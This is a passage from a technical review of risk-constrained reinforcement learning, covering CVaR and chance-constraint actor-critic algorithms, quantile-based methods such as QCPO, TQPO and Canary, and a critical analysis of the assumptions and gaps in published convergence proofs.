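Successive terms cancel, so for ν ≥ 0 the discounted per-step penalties add up to the discounted terminal penalty. If the undiscounted example had a fourth step with a cost of 5, the original scheme would apply a penalty of 320 at the end, while the new one would apply 120 on the third step and 200 on the fourth. Muni and colleagues describe the signal as dense, but with non-negative costs and a positive ν it is still zero until the allowance runs out. They developed the new scheme for optimising CVaR alone, though the terms also cancel for any fixed λ.

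The redistribution matters more in tasks that never end, where a terminal penalty never applies. Muni and colleagues prove that the only bounded solution of the original Bellman equation is then zero everywhere, so a critic could satisfy the equation without making useful predictions.

Luo and Delage describe a method by Kim and Min that also gives weight to early steps. It trains a model to predict the probability that an episode will end in the tail and multiplies each step's reward by that probability.

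### The updates after each step

The critic of Chow and colleagues is linear. It approximates V(x, s) by v·φ(x, s), where φ is a fixed list of features and v is a list of learned weights. After a move from (x, s) to (x′, s′), the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error

δ = (cost of the step) + γ v·φ(x′, s′) − v·φ(x, s),

where the cost is −r, or the penalty at the terminal state. A positive δ means that things went worse than the critic predicted. The critic and the policy then change as follows:

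v ← v + a₄ δ φ(x, s)

θ ← θ − a₂ δ ∇ log π(a | x, s; θ) / (1 − γ).

The first update raises the critic's prediction after a bad surprise, and the second makes the action that led to it less likely. The multiplier follows

λ ← λ + a₁ ( ν − β + 1[x is terminal] × (−s)⁺ / ((1 − α)(1 − γ)) ).

The critic moves fastest, followed by ν, θ and λ, so their step sizes a₄, a₃, a₂ and a₁ shrink progressively faster. The critic comes first because the policy update and one of the two versions of the ν-update rely on its predictions. The order of the other three, the projections and the doubling of λmax are the same as in the trajectory-based algorithm. When an episode ends, the process restarts at (x₀, ν) with the latest ν.

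During an episode, the term in the λ-update is ν − β regardless of the costs incurred, and the excess enters only at the end. Chow and Ghavamzadeh proposed using two critics, one for the objective and one for the expected excess without the factor λ. The second critic's prediction replaces the terminal term, so λ can respond during the episode. Chow and colleagues later judged this approach less desirable because it adds approximation error and slows convergence.

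### Two ways to update ν

The fully incremental algorithm updates ν at every step. From the formula for L, the slope in ν is λ plus the slope of V(x₀, ν), which the algorithm reads off the critic by trying two nearby values:

ν ← ν − a₃ ( λ + [ v·φ(x₀, ν + Δ) − v·φ(x₀, ν − Δ) ] / (2Δ) ).

Chow and colleagues call this simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which perturbs many variables at once. With a single variable, it is an ordinary two-sided difference.

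The ten costs from the earlier example illustrate the SPSA estimate, with α = 0.8, λ = 2, ν = 5 and Δ = 1. The average excess is 5.8 at ν = 4 and 4.9 at ν = 6. Multiplying by λ/(1 − α) = 10 gives 58 and 49, so the slope between the two points is (49 − 58)/2 = −4.5. If the critic is exact and the policy ignores s, the estimated ν-gradient is λ − 4.5 = −2.5. The trajectory-based formula gave −3, which is the slope on one side of the kink at ν = 5. The slope on the other side is −2, and the SPSA estimate is the average of the two.

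The weak point is the division by Δ, which magnifies the critic's errors when Δ is small. If the two predictions are off by 0.5 in opposite directions and Δ = 0.1, the slope is off by 5. Chow and colleagues therefore require the critic's error to vanish faster than Δ. The critic also has to extrapolate to make its predictions at ν ± Δ, because current episodes all start with an allowance of ν.

The semi-trajectory algorithm avoids the critic for this update and waits until the episode ends with an allowance of s:

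ν ← ν − a₃ λ ( 1 − 1[s ≤ 0] / (1 − α) ).

This is the trajectory-based update with a batch of one. Chow and colleagues write that this version also updates λ only at the end of the episode, but their pseudocode updates it at every step. Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2014 pseudocode updates both at the end of the episode.

The two versions measure different slopes when the policy uses s. A higher ν gives the agent a larger starting allowance, and the policy may respond with costlier actions. SPSA includes this response because V(x₀, ν) reflects how the current policy would act with each allowance. The semi-trajectory update counts only how the excess changes for the actions actually taken. If the policy is optimal at every starting allowance, the two slopes agree wherever they exist, but during learning they can move ν in different directions.

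### Which states the samples should come from

In the gradient of a discounted objective, a state reached at step t has weight γᵗ. The discounted occupation measure scales these weights into a probability distribution, giving step t a total probability of (1 − γ)γᵗ. Chow and colleagues warn that their estimates for θ and λ are unbiased only if the agent samples from this distribution, and their convergence theorem assumes that it does. An agent that follows its policy visits steps 0 and 100 once each per episode, although at γ = 0.99 the later step should count only 37% as much.

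The agent could sample correctly by stopping each run with probability 1 − γ after every step and keeping only the last step. At γ = 0.99 this discards about 99% of the data, and Chow and Ghavamzadeh acknowledge that such sampling can be wasteful. The agent would also rarely sample the terminal penalty, because in episodes of 1,000 steps only about one draw in 2.3 million would land on the terminal state.

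Following the policy without a correction distorts the λ-update. With γ = 0.95 and an episode of 20 steps, the excess enters with a weight of 1/(1 − γ) = 20 in one update out of 21, so its average weight is 0.95. The correct weight is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so the λ-update overweights the excess by a factor of 2.7.

Chow and Ghavamzadeh replace 1/(1 − γ) in the λ-update with γᵗ when the agent follows its policy. This works in their semi-trajectory version, where λ changes once per episode, but their fully incremental version adds ν − β at every step and the excess only once. In the undiscounted example with β = 25, the episode's estimate of the λ-gradient should be 10 + 60 − 25 = +45. The incremental updates at the four states, including the terminal one, add up to 4 × (−15) + 60 = 0, so λ would not rise.

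The caveat applies to discounted actor-critic methods in general. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, observe that the theoretical policy update includes a factor γᵗ that practitioners usually leave out. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, report that when Zhang and colleagues restored the factor in PPO, the version without it still did better on some tasks. They also prove that updates without the factor still reach the optimal value when the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action. For more general policies, they show that the error in the normalised gradient shrinks at least linearly as γ approaches 1. These results are encouraging for the augmented process but do not cover it directly, because they assume that an episode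 can start in any state, whereas the augmented process always starts at (x₀, ν), and they do not account for the changing ν and λ.

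## Constraining the probability of a large cost

Chow and colleagues also adapt their trajectory-based and actor-critic algorithms to the chance constraint P(Z ≥ z) ≤ 1 − α, which limits the probability that the episode cost Z reaches a threshold z. The designer fixes z in advance, so the algorithms don't have to search for the VaR and no longer need the variable ν. An episode whose cost equals z counts as a violation, so if the cost is the number of unsafe steps, z must be 26 to permit 25 of them.

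### The indicator updates

The average of the indicator 1[Z ≥ z] is the violation probability, so the Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = −E[R] + λ ( P(Z ≥ z) − (1 − α) ).

The score-function estimator applies to the indicator as it did to the excess, and one batch gives

θ ← θ + a₂ × average of Sⱼ ( Rⱼ − λ 1[Zⱼ ≥ z] )

λ ← λ + a₁ ( (share of episodes with Zⱼ ≥ z) − (1 − α) ).

Two timescales are enough, a fast one for θ and a slow one for λ.

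In the earlier example with ten costs, if z = 10 and α = 0.9, two episodes reach the threshold and the constraint permits one, so λ rises by 0.1 times the step size. The episodes with costs of 20 and 40 each lose λ from their returns, and the episode with a cost of 7 loses nothing. Under the CVaR constraint, with ν at 7.5, the penalty for the episode with a cost of 40 was 2.6 times the penalty for the one with a cost of 20.

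The multiplier λ is now the penalty for one violation, in units of reward. If crossing the threshold gains a robot 50 more reward, λ has to exceed 50 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. λ rises much faster than it falls. At α = 0.95, a policy that always crosses the threshold raises λ by 0.95 times the step size at each update, while a policy that never does lowers it by only 0.05 times the step size. If λ overshoots early in training, the policy can therefore stay overcautious for a long time.

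### The actor-critic version

The augmented state is again the pair (x, s), but the allowance s starts at z instead of ν. Costs are undiscounted, so each step subtracts its cost from s. At the terminal state, the agent incurs a penalty of λ if s ≤ 0 and nothing otherwise. With z = 10, three steps that cost 3, 4 and 6 reduce the allowance to −3, so the agent incurs the penalty λ. The penalty would be the same if the last step cost 60.

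The critic, the policy and the multiplier all change once per episode. The critic and policy updates add up the temporal-difference errors of the steps, and the multiplier follows

λ ← λ + a₁ ( 1[s ≤ 0] − (1 − α) ).

The critic changes fastest and λ slowest. Without discounting, an agent that follows its policy visits states in the right proportions, so the sampling problem of the CVaR version does not arise. The critic also no longer has to track a changing starting allowance.

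If costs cannot be negative, an agent that has used up its cost allowance will incur the penalty λ whatever it does next, so the best policy for the rest of the episode ignores cost. For example, a robot that has used up its allowed unsafe steps has no reason to avoid another 500. A CVaR constraint would still add a penalty of λ/(1 − α) for each of them.

A critic can learn from near misses, which the indicator alone does not distinguish from safer episodes. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write the violation probability as a recursion in which its value at (x, s) is the average of its values at the next states, each with the reduced allowance. An episode that ends just below the threshold passes through states where this probability is high, and a critic can learn to avoid them. Lu and Yi apply the recursion to problems with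 finitely many states, using an estimated model of the environment. They round costs up and the starting allowance down so that any rounding error overstates the violation probability. One set of transition estimates then bounds the violation probability of every candidate policy. The method requires a planner that can solve the resulting constrained problem, which they do not claim is computationally easy.

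### Where the indicator gives no direction

If no episode in a batch reaches the threshold, the θ-update depends only on the reward, and λ falls. This happens often when violations are rare. For example, if the true violation probability is 2%, about 55% of batches of 30 episodes contain no violation.

The penalty is also uninformative when every episode exceeds the threshold. Suppose an untrained robot has between 60 and 90 unsafe steps in every episode, and the threshold is 26. Every episode then has the same penalty, and because scores average to zero, the penalty only adds noise to the gradient. Reducing 90 unsafe steps to 60 doesn't change the penalty, but it would reduce the CVaR excess.

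Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, measure the noise by relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For a batch of N episodes and a current violation probability p, the relative variance grows like 1/(pN) for the indicator estimates and like 1/((1 − α)N) for CVaR. With 1,000 episodes and p = 2%, about 20 episodes contain a violation, and the estimated violation probability has a standard error of 22% of its true value. At p = 0.1%, the standard error is as large as the probability itself. The indicator therefore becomes less informative as the policy becomes safer, while CVaR always uses the same share of the batch.

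Guarantees that hold throughout training need a lot of data. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) limit the probability that a robot leaves a safe set during an episode. Instead of using a Lagrange multiplier, they solve a small optimisation problem at each update. It finds the direction closest to the reward gradient that keeps the constraint satisfied or reduces the violation. They prove that, with high probability, the violation stays below a level set by the bias of the estimates and a sampling error. For a sampling error of 0.01 and 90% confidence over 1,000 updates, their formula requires roughly 200,000 episodes per update, and possibly more to estimate the gradient. Their practical version uses PPO-style estimates and does not meet all the assumptions of the proof. They ran the resulting policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid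 and a Crazyflie drone without further training.

### Quantile constraints in deep reinforcement learning

Later methods replace the chance constraint with an equivalent limit on VaR, the α-quantile of the episode cost. The gap between the quantile and the threshold is a more useful signal than the indicator, because it shrinks as costs fall from 90 to 60 even if every episode still exceeds the threshold. However, the usual policy-gradient formula does not apply, because a quantile is not an average.

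*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) introduces QCPO, a PPO-based algorithm built around an approximate gradient. A neural network learns to predict several quantiles of the remaining cost from each state by quantile regression. For the 90% quantile, this method weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles at the value that one cost in ten exceeds.

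For the gradient, Jung and colleagues express the quantile approximately as the mean of a sum, by adding an artificial cost to each step. If q(x) is the quantile of the remaining cost from state x, a step with cost c that leads to x′ has the additional cost

(w − 1) × (c + γ q(x′)).

The weight w compares the probability density of finishing exactly at the quantile q(x) after the step with the density before it. Steps that make such a finish more likely have w above 1 and count for more, because a quantile depends only on the episodes near it. QCPO obtains the densities by fitting a Weibull distribution to the highest predicted quantiles. Under this distribution, the probability of exceeding a cost y is exp(−(y/b)ᵏ), and networks learn b and k for each state. The algorithm computes the additional cost under the old policy and holds it fixed during an update, which is reasonable if the policy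 changes little.

The derivation assumes deterministic transitions and a smooth cost distribution. Two of the three test tasks place new goals at random, so the theory does not strictly cover them. All three are Safety Gym tasks of 1,000 steps, with a cost threshold of 15 and a permitted violation probability of 0.1 or 0.2. Over ten seeds, QCPO kept the violation probability close to its target on every task. PPO-Lagrangian held the mean cost near 15, but the cost exceeded 15 in about 35% of episodes. WCSAC, which computes CVaR from a Gaussian, met the target on only one task, where QCPO earned a higher return. Jung and colleagues measured violations over the latest 100 episodes, so a deviation of three percentage points from a 10% target is within one standard error for a single run.

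*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024) presents TQPO, an algorithm that estimates the quantile without fitting a distribution. TQPO keeps a running estimate q of the quantile and moves it a fraction of the way towards the empirical quantile of each batch. The exact gradient of a quantile is the gradient of P(Z > q), with q held fixed, divided by the probability density at q. TQPO omits the density because it is hard to estimate. The density is always positive, so omitting it does not change the gradient's direction. The resulting update is the indicator update of Chow and colleagues, with the moving quantile q in place of the fixed threshold z. About 1 − α of the episodes lie above q however safe the policy is, so using q removes both cases in which the indicator gives no direction.

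The printed formulas have the wrong sign. They subtract λ for episodes whose cost is below the quantile, which would encourage high-cost episodes. An implementation should penalise episodes above the quantile instead. The measured quantiles fell to the threshold, which suggests that the experiments used the correct sign.

The "tilt" adjusts updates to the multiplier λ, which changes in proportion to q − z. With z = 15, a policy whose quantile is 60 raises λ by 45 times the step size, whereas a policy with no cost lowers it by only 15 times the step size. To compensate, TQPO tracks how often recent quantile estimates were below the threshold. If none were, it multiplies increases in λ by about 0.09 and decreases by 1. The two factors move closer together as more estimates fall below the threshold.

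Li and colleagues compared the two algorithms on versions of the same three tasks, with five seeds and a threshold of 15.

| Task and target | QCPO return | QCPO episodes within threshold | TQPO return | TQPO episodes within threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv, 90% | 8.6 | 92% | 16.1 | 89% |
| SimpleEnv, 95% | 2.1 | 97% | 14.2 | 95% |
| DynamicEnv, 90% | 10.0 | 91% | 14.4 | 90% |
| DynamicEnv, 95% | 3.5 | 97% | 12.5 | 94% |
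| GremlinEnv, 90% | 0.33 | 92% | 0.77 | 90% |
| GremlinEnv, 95% | −1.43 | 94% | −0.66 | 93% |

TQPO had a higher return in every setting, but it finished one or two points short of the target in three of the six, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it says that TQPO fully meets the safety requirements. The reason for the higher return also varies. On SimpleEnv at 95%, TQPO without the tilt already had a return of 10.3. On DynamicEnv, the same version's return was only 5.3, so most of the improvement there came from the multiplier's step size rather than the new quantile gradient.

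Another approach models the tail with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which costs exceed the mean. They add a quantile of this distribution to the mean cost and require the sum to stay within the budget. The quantile is held fixed within each update, so it tightens the budget without changing the direction of the cost gradient. In effect, the method is a mean-cost constraint with a safety margin that adapts to the tail. Gao and colleagues report zero constraint violations on several tasks with a limit of 25, but their learning curves show the average cost, which can be below 25 while many episodes are above it.

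### A bound from the mean and the variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid tail estimates entirely. Their algorithm, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ:

P(Z ≥ m + t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²) for any t > 0.

Setting t = z − m and requiring the right-hand side to be at most 1 − α gives the condition

m + σ √( α / (1 − α) ) ≤ z.

Suppose the mean is 20, the standard deviation is 10 and the permitted probability is 0.1. The square root is 3, so the threshold must be at least 20 + 3 × 10 = 50. If the costs were Gaussian, the 90% quantile would be only 32.8. The threshold is higher because the bound assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. A policy whose cost is 50 in 10% of episodes and 16.7 in the rest has this mean and standard deviation, so no lower threshold is safe for every such distribution.

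The condition is stricter even than a CVaR constraint. For the ten costs at α = 0.8, the Cantelli bound is 32.2, while the CVaR is 30. Unusually low costs increase the variance just as unusually high ones do, so the bound can fall when a cost rises. For example, raising the lowest of the ten costs from 0 to 1 would slightly lower the bound.

To estimate the variance, Canary needs the mean of Z², which it computes by splitting Z² into one term per step. Without discounting, a step with cost c after an accumulated cost of y adds c² + 2yc. Costs of 3, 4 and 6 add 9, 40 and 120, which sum to 169, the square of 13. Because each term depends on y, the state must again include the accumulated cost. The advantage is that every episode with any cost contributes to the estimates, and their relative variance does not grow as the permitted probability shrinks. This advantage disappears if most episodes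 have zero cost.

Canary then updates the policy within a trust region, as CPO does, subject to the Cantelli condition and a limit of z on the mean cost. While it predicts that no policy in the region satisfies both constraints, it ignores reward and reduces the mean cost first and the Cantelli violation second.

Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to the Cantelli condition. Like the original, the new bound leaves out estimation error and grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1. The experiments used undiscounted costs, for which the bound gives no finite guarantee.

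The tests allowed a violation probability of 2% and used 30 seeds per task. EcoAnt is a simulated walker whose cost is battery use, PointGoal is a navigation task, and IcyLake is a four-by-four grid with icy squares. The comparison includes CVaR-CPO, a trust-region method with a CVaR constraint, and CPO with the indicator as its cost. Each cell gives the average violation probability and return over the second half of training.

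| Task and threshold | Canary | CPO with indicator | CVaR-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, 150 | 0.2%, return 81 | 3.0%, return 203 | 3.8%, return 123 |
| PointGoal, 100 | 1.1%, return 4.0 | 6.0%, return 12.1 | 1.5%, return 6.4 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | 1.6%, return 0.67 | 4.1%, return 0.96 | 2.0%, return 0.93 |

Canary stayed within the limit on all 30 seeds of EcoAnt and on 87% of seeds in each of the other tasks. CVaR-CPO stayed within it on 87% of seeds in PointGoal, 53% in IcyLake and none in EcoAnt. Canary had the lowest return of the three methods on every task. Unconstrained PPO had returns of 1,321 on EcoAnt and 69 on PointGoal.

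Canary never settled within its own constraint on EcoAnt and PointGoal. A limit of 2% requires the threshold to be seven standard deviations above the mean, but the median distances were 6.1 and 5.0, for which Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 2.6% and 3.8%, respectively. The measured rates were lower because the actual cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case, so the safety on these two tasks is an empirical result that the inequality does not guarantee. Assuming Gaussian costs would have underestimated the risk by far more than Cantelli's inequality overestimated it. On EcoAnt, that assumption gives a violation probability of about one in a billion, roughly one two-millionth of the measured rate.

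## What the convergence theorems assume and prove

Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms for the CVaR constraint converge almost surely (with probability 1 over the randomness of the episodes) to a locally optimal policy. Theorem 7 covers the trajectory-based algorithm, and Theorem 12 covers the two actor-critic versions. A locally optimal policy satisfies the constraint, and no slightly different policy that also satisfies it has a higher average return, though better policies may exist further away. Both theorems concern the limit of infinitely many iterations and give no rate of convergence.

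The survey *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) explains why a local guarantee is the realistic goal. The Lagrangian is generally not convex in θ, so where gradient steps end can depend on where they start. A related problem, finding the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance, is NP-hard even when the transition probabilities are known.

### The assumptions

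Theorem 7 needs five conditions:

- The process has finitely many states and actions. A robot with continuous joint angles falls outside the theorem.
- Every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, whatever the policy. A time limit ensures this, but the state must then include a clock.
- The action probabilities are differentiable in θ, and their gradients are Lipschitz continuous, which means that moving θ by some distance changes the gradient by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. Softmax policies with smooth inputs qualify. Networks with ReLU units generally do not, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero.
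- Some policy keeps CVaR strictly below β. If costs cannot be negative, a budget of zero violates this condition.
- The step sizes shrink at suitable and clearly separated rates.

Theorem 12 adds two conditions. First, the agent must sample from the discounted occupation measure. Chow and colleagues leave a proof for agents that simply follow their policy to future work. Second, the critic's error, measured as the largest gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation in any augmented state, must vanish. A gap of ε can mean an error of ε/(1 − γ) in the predicted cost, so at γ = 0.99 a gap of 0.01 can mean an error of 1. A linear critic with fixed features meets the second condition only if those features can represent the limiting policy's expected cost exactly. Without the second condition, the proof shows only that, for a fixed λ, θ converges to a point where the critic's approximation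 of the gradient is zero.

Three technical conditions behind Theorem 12 need rewording, but none undermines the main argument. The first excludes features that can represent a constant function. This rules out a table with one entry per state, the simplest critic that could be exact, and the discounted problem does not need the condition. The second requires a single bound on the effect of ν on the critic's prediction to hold for all weights v. Doubling v doubles the effect, so only a critic that ignores ν at the initial state could satisfy this. A bound over the weights the critic reaches would be enough. The third requires the sum of (a₂/Δ)² to be finite, where Δ is the perturbation in the SPSA estimate, but the proof needs the sum of (a₃/Δ)² to be finite, where a₃ is the larger step size used in the ν-update.

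Chow and colleagues also sketch proofs of matching theorems for the chance constraint, where ν drops out.

### How far apart the step sizes are

Each step size must have an infinite sum, so that the variable can move any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the accumulated noise fades to zero. The ratios a₁/a₂ and a₂/a₃ must also approach zero. The step sizes a₃ = k^−0.6 for ν, a₂ = k^−0.8 for θ and a₁ = 1/k for λ at iteration k meet all these conditions.

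| Iteration k | Step of ν | Step of θ | Step of λ | Ratio at each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0040 | 0.00063 | 0.0001 | 6.3 |
| 10 billion | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 |

The proof treats ν as settled before θ moves, and θ as settled before λ moves. After 10,000 iterations, a factor of 6.3 between step sizes makes this only roughly true. Other powers of k do not help much, because the exponents must be above 0.5 and at most 1, so the fastest and slowest steps differ by a factor of less than √k, which is 100 after 10,000 iterations. The actor-critic algorithms have to fit four step sizes into the same range. With exponents of 0.55, 0.7, 0.85 and 1, the ratio between successive step sizes is only 4 after 10,000 iterations. The theorem permits constant multipliers, which can widen the gaps from the start.

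A step size of 1/k also makes λ slow to adjust. If the measured violation stays at 1, λ rises by 9.8 in the first 10,000 iterations, but rising by another 10 takes more than 200 million iterations. Deep reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by using constant step sizes. The theorem does not cover these because they violate the condition on the sum of squares.

### How the proof works

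Each update is a small step along an average gradient, plus zero-mean noise. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out and the variables follow a continuous-time system. Chow and colleagues analyse this system one variable at a time, from the fastest to the slowest. For each variable, they hold the slower ones fixed and assume the faster ones have converged.

The gradient of the Lagrangian L with respect to ν jumps wherever ν equals a possible episode cost, so the proof describes the limit of the ν updates with a differential inclusion instead of an ordinary differential equation. A differential inclusion permits any velocity from a set, and at these jumps the set contains the negatives of all the subgradients. Because L is convex in ν, the difference between L and its minimum over ν is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every path until the system comes to rest. So ν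 converges to a minimiser ν*(θ), which is the VaR of the current policy if the minimiser is unique.

The policy parameters θ then follow the negative gradient of L, with a projection that keeps them within their range. L decreases along this path at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, except at the edge of the range, so L is again the Lyapunov function. Chow and colleagues conclude that θ converges to a point θ*(λ) and argue by contradiction that this point is a local minimum.

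For λ, let L*(λ) be the value of L once ν and θ have converged. A change of λ also changes the policy, but at a minimum of L a small change of policy has no first-order effect on L. By the envelope theorem from mathematical economics, the slope of L* is therefore the constraint violation H − β, where H is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression. The λ-update thus climbs L* and ends at a local maximum λ*.

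Suppose λ* is below its upper limit λmax. Then H cannot exceed β, because λ would still be rising. If H is below β, then λ* must be 0, because λ would otherwise still be falling. Either way λ*(H − β) = 0, a condition known as complementary slackness. The limit is then a local saddle point, and for any nearby θ and ν that satisfy H ≤ β,

−E[R] ≥ L(θ, ν, λ*) ≥ L(θ*, ν*, λ*) = −E[R*],

where R* is the return of the limiting policy. The first inequality holds because the penalty term is zero or negative, the second because (θ*, ν*) is a local minimum, and the equality because of complementary slackness. No nearby policy within the budget has a higher average return.

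### Two shorter published arguments

In 2014, Prashanth outlined a proof with the same structure, using four timescales because CVaR has its own running estimate. For the VaR estimate, the outline relies on a general result that requires the average update to be Lipschitz in ν. That average is 1 − P(Z ≥ ν)/(1 − α) up to sign. Because Prashanth assumes finitely many states and a fixed cost for each state and action, it jumps at every possible episode cost, so the result does not apply directly. The differential inclusion used by Chow and colleagues can handle these jumps.

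The outline projects λ but not θ. Under a softmax policy, θ can grow without bound if one action is always better than the others, so the proof needs a projection or another argument that θ stays bounded. For the λ-update and the saddle point, Prashanth refers to earlier proofs for other constrained problems and to the envelope theorem. Only the first step of the proof changes for the mini-batch algorithm, because the batch averages converge by the law of large numbers.

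Prashanth and Fu state a more cautious result for a general risk constraint. For a fixed λ, they show that θ converges to the set of stationary points, where the projected gradient is zero, but do not claim that these points are local minima. They also state that λ converges to a fixed point. To show that the limit satisfies the constraint, they invoke the envelope theorem and omit the details. Their conclusion also requires λ* < λmax, which excludes the spurious fixed points that Chow and colleagues describe.

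### Analysis: value-at-risk can jump

The examples from here on are independent analysis, not published results. They test three steps in the proof of Theorem 7.

Chow and colleagues state that ν*(θ) is a Lipschitz function of θ, as the theorem on separated timescales requires. But a finite process with bounded episodes has only finitely many possible episode costs, and VaR is always one of them, so VaR either stays constant or jumps as θ changes.

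Suppose an episode costs 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and α = 0.9. VaR is 0 for p ≤ 0.1 and 10 for p > 0.1. CVaR equals 100p up to p = 0.1 and 10 from there on, so it is continuous. But its slope drops from 100 to 0 at p = 0.1, so the θ-update also changes abruptly there.

CVaR stays continuous where VaR jumps. One could describe θ by a differential inclusion as well, which would probably give convergence to points that are stationary in a weaker sense, and these can include kinks that are not minima. Adding random noise to the costs would also make VaR continuous, but VaR could still change steeply. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, it changes at a rate of about 670,000 per unit of p in the middle of the former jump.

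The flat part of the CVaR curve causes a more serious failure. Suppose the agent takes a risky action with probability p, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 10, and otherwise gets no reward and no cost. With β = 5, any p up to 0.05 satisfies the constraint. If p starts at 0.5, ν settles at 10. No episode costs more than 10, so the penalty is zero for any λ. The reward pushes p towards 1 while λ climbs to λmax, and the algorithm keeps doubling λmax forever, even though many policies satisfy the constraint.

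In an actual run, ν fluctuates around 10 and creates small penalties when it falls below 10, but these fluctuations shrink with the step size. It helps more if costs vary among the bad episodes. With the same Gaussian noise, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers CVaR from 11.40 to 11.27. CVaR changes only slightly with p, but a large enough λ can now change the policy.

### Analysis: the limit may not be a local minimum

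Chow and colleagues' proof that θ converges to a local minimum is circular. They assume that the limit is not a local minimum, so some nearby point has a lower value of L. They then start a path at the nearby point with the lowest L and apply their earlier result that L is no higher at a path's limit than at its start. This gives a contradiction only if the new path returns to the same limit, and the earlier result covers only paths that start near a point already known to be a local minimum.

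Suppose that at the current λ, L equals θ³ for θ between −1 and 1. Gradient descent from 0.5 approaches 0, where the slope is zero, even though every negative θ has a lower L. From −0.1, it moves away from 0 and continues to −1.

The best reply is that noise in the gradient estimate tends to push θ off any point where L curves downwards in some direction, and the gradient then carries it away. A proof of this would need noise in every such direction, but Theorem 7 limits only how large the noise can be. The noise can also fade, because the score of a nearly deterministic policy is almost always close to zero. Flat points such as 0 in the example are harder still, because the iterates approach them so slowly that the shrinking noise may never carry the iterates across. Without an extra assumption about noise, the safe claim for a fixed λ is that the iterates converge to stationary points,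 as Prashanth and Fu say.

### Analysis: the policy can jump as λ changes

The λ step assumes that θ*(λ) is Lipschitz in λ. An example has two policies, a budget of β = 3 and an objective cost that the agent minimises.

| Policy | Objective cost | CVaR | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 + 2λ |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 − λ |

Policy A has the lower Lagrangian when λ is below 1/3, and policy B when λ is above 1/3. If an agent always adopted the policy with the lower Lagrangian, it would switch from A to B as λ rose past 1/3, and the λ-gradient would jump from +2 to −1 without ever being zero. λ would therefore keep returning to 1/3 and the agent would keep switching, spending a third of its time on A, which violates the constraint.

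A gradient method may instead get stuck near B if B is a local minimum for every λ. The multiplier λ then falls to 0 and stays there, with CVaR at 2 and a third of the budget unused. Theorem 7 allows this outcome because B is locally optimal, even if a distant policy has an objective cost of 1.5 and a CVaR of exactly 3. Chow and colleagues report a solution with a slack constraint in their first experiment and attribute it to local optimality.

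Jumps can also prevent convergence. In one example, an episode consists of one decision among three actions, with α = 0.9, β = 5 and a single parameter θ between −2 and 2.

| Action | Objective cost | Constraint cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | (θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 + θ + 2) / 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0.05 − 0.01θ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | the remainder |

Action 2 always has a probability below 0.1, so VaR stays at 0 and CVaR is 5 − θ. The constraint requires θ ≥ 0. The average objective cost rises with θ in that range, so the best permitted policy has θ = 0. The slope of the Lagrangian in θ is

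θ³ − θ + 1 − λ,

which is zero at θ = 0 only if λ = 1. At λ = 1, however, θ = 0 is a local maximum of the Lagrangian, so gradient descent moves away from it. The problem has no local saddle point.

While θ is negative, the policy violates the constraint and λ rises. The local minimum at negative θ disappears when λ reaches about 1.38, and θ jumps from −0.58 to 1.15. CVaR falls from 5.58 to 3.85, and λ begins to fall. At λ = 0.62 the local minimum at positive θ disappears, θ jumps to −1.15, CVaR rises to 6.15, and the cycle starts again. These are the equations of the van der Pol oscillator, which never settles. If a₁ = 1/k and the timescales are fully separated, each cycle takes about five times as many iterations as the previous one, so a long stretch without a jump can look like convergence.

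This example satisfies every assumption of Theorem 7 and contradicts its conclusion. The error is in the envelope step, where Chow and colleagues prove that L* has no jumps. They use a bound that holds for the lowest value of L over all policies, but they apply it to a local minimum. In the example, L drops from 2.08 to 1.33 when θ jumps to the right. Prashanth and Fu's second result, on the convergence of λ, fails for the same reason.

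The same policy also cycles under a mean-cost budget of 0.5 or under a 5% limit on the probability that the cost reaches 10, so the weakness is not specific to CVaR.

One could object that the example depends on an artificially restricted policy, since an agent free to choose any probabilities would always take action 3, which has zero cost. Theorem 7 also covers restricted policies, but a flexible neural network may be less likely to get stuck in this way, and later duality results depend on how flexible the policy is.

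A more practical fix is to dampen the multiplier. Suppose the θ-update uses λ plus c times the current violation, like the proportional part of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel's PID controller. The slope in the example becomes θ³ + (c − 1)θ + 1 − λ. For any c above 1, this slope always increases with θ, so each λ has a single minimum, which moves smoothly as λ changes. The updates then converge to the constrained optimum, θ = 0 and λ = 1.

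### What survives if a step fails

The analysis of ν is correct in all these examples. For a fixed policy and a fixed positive λ, ν converges to a minimiser of the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression.

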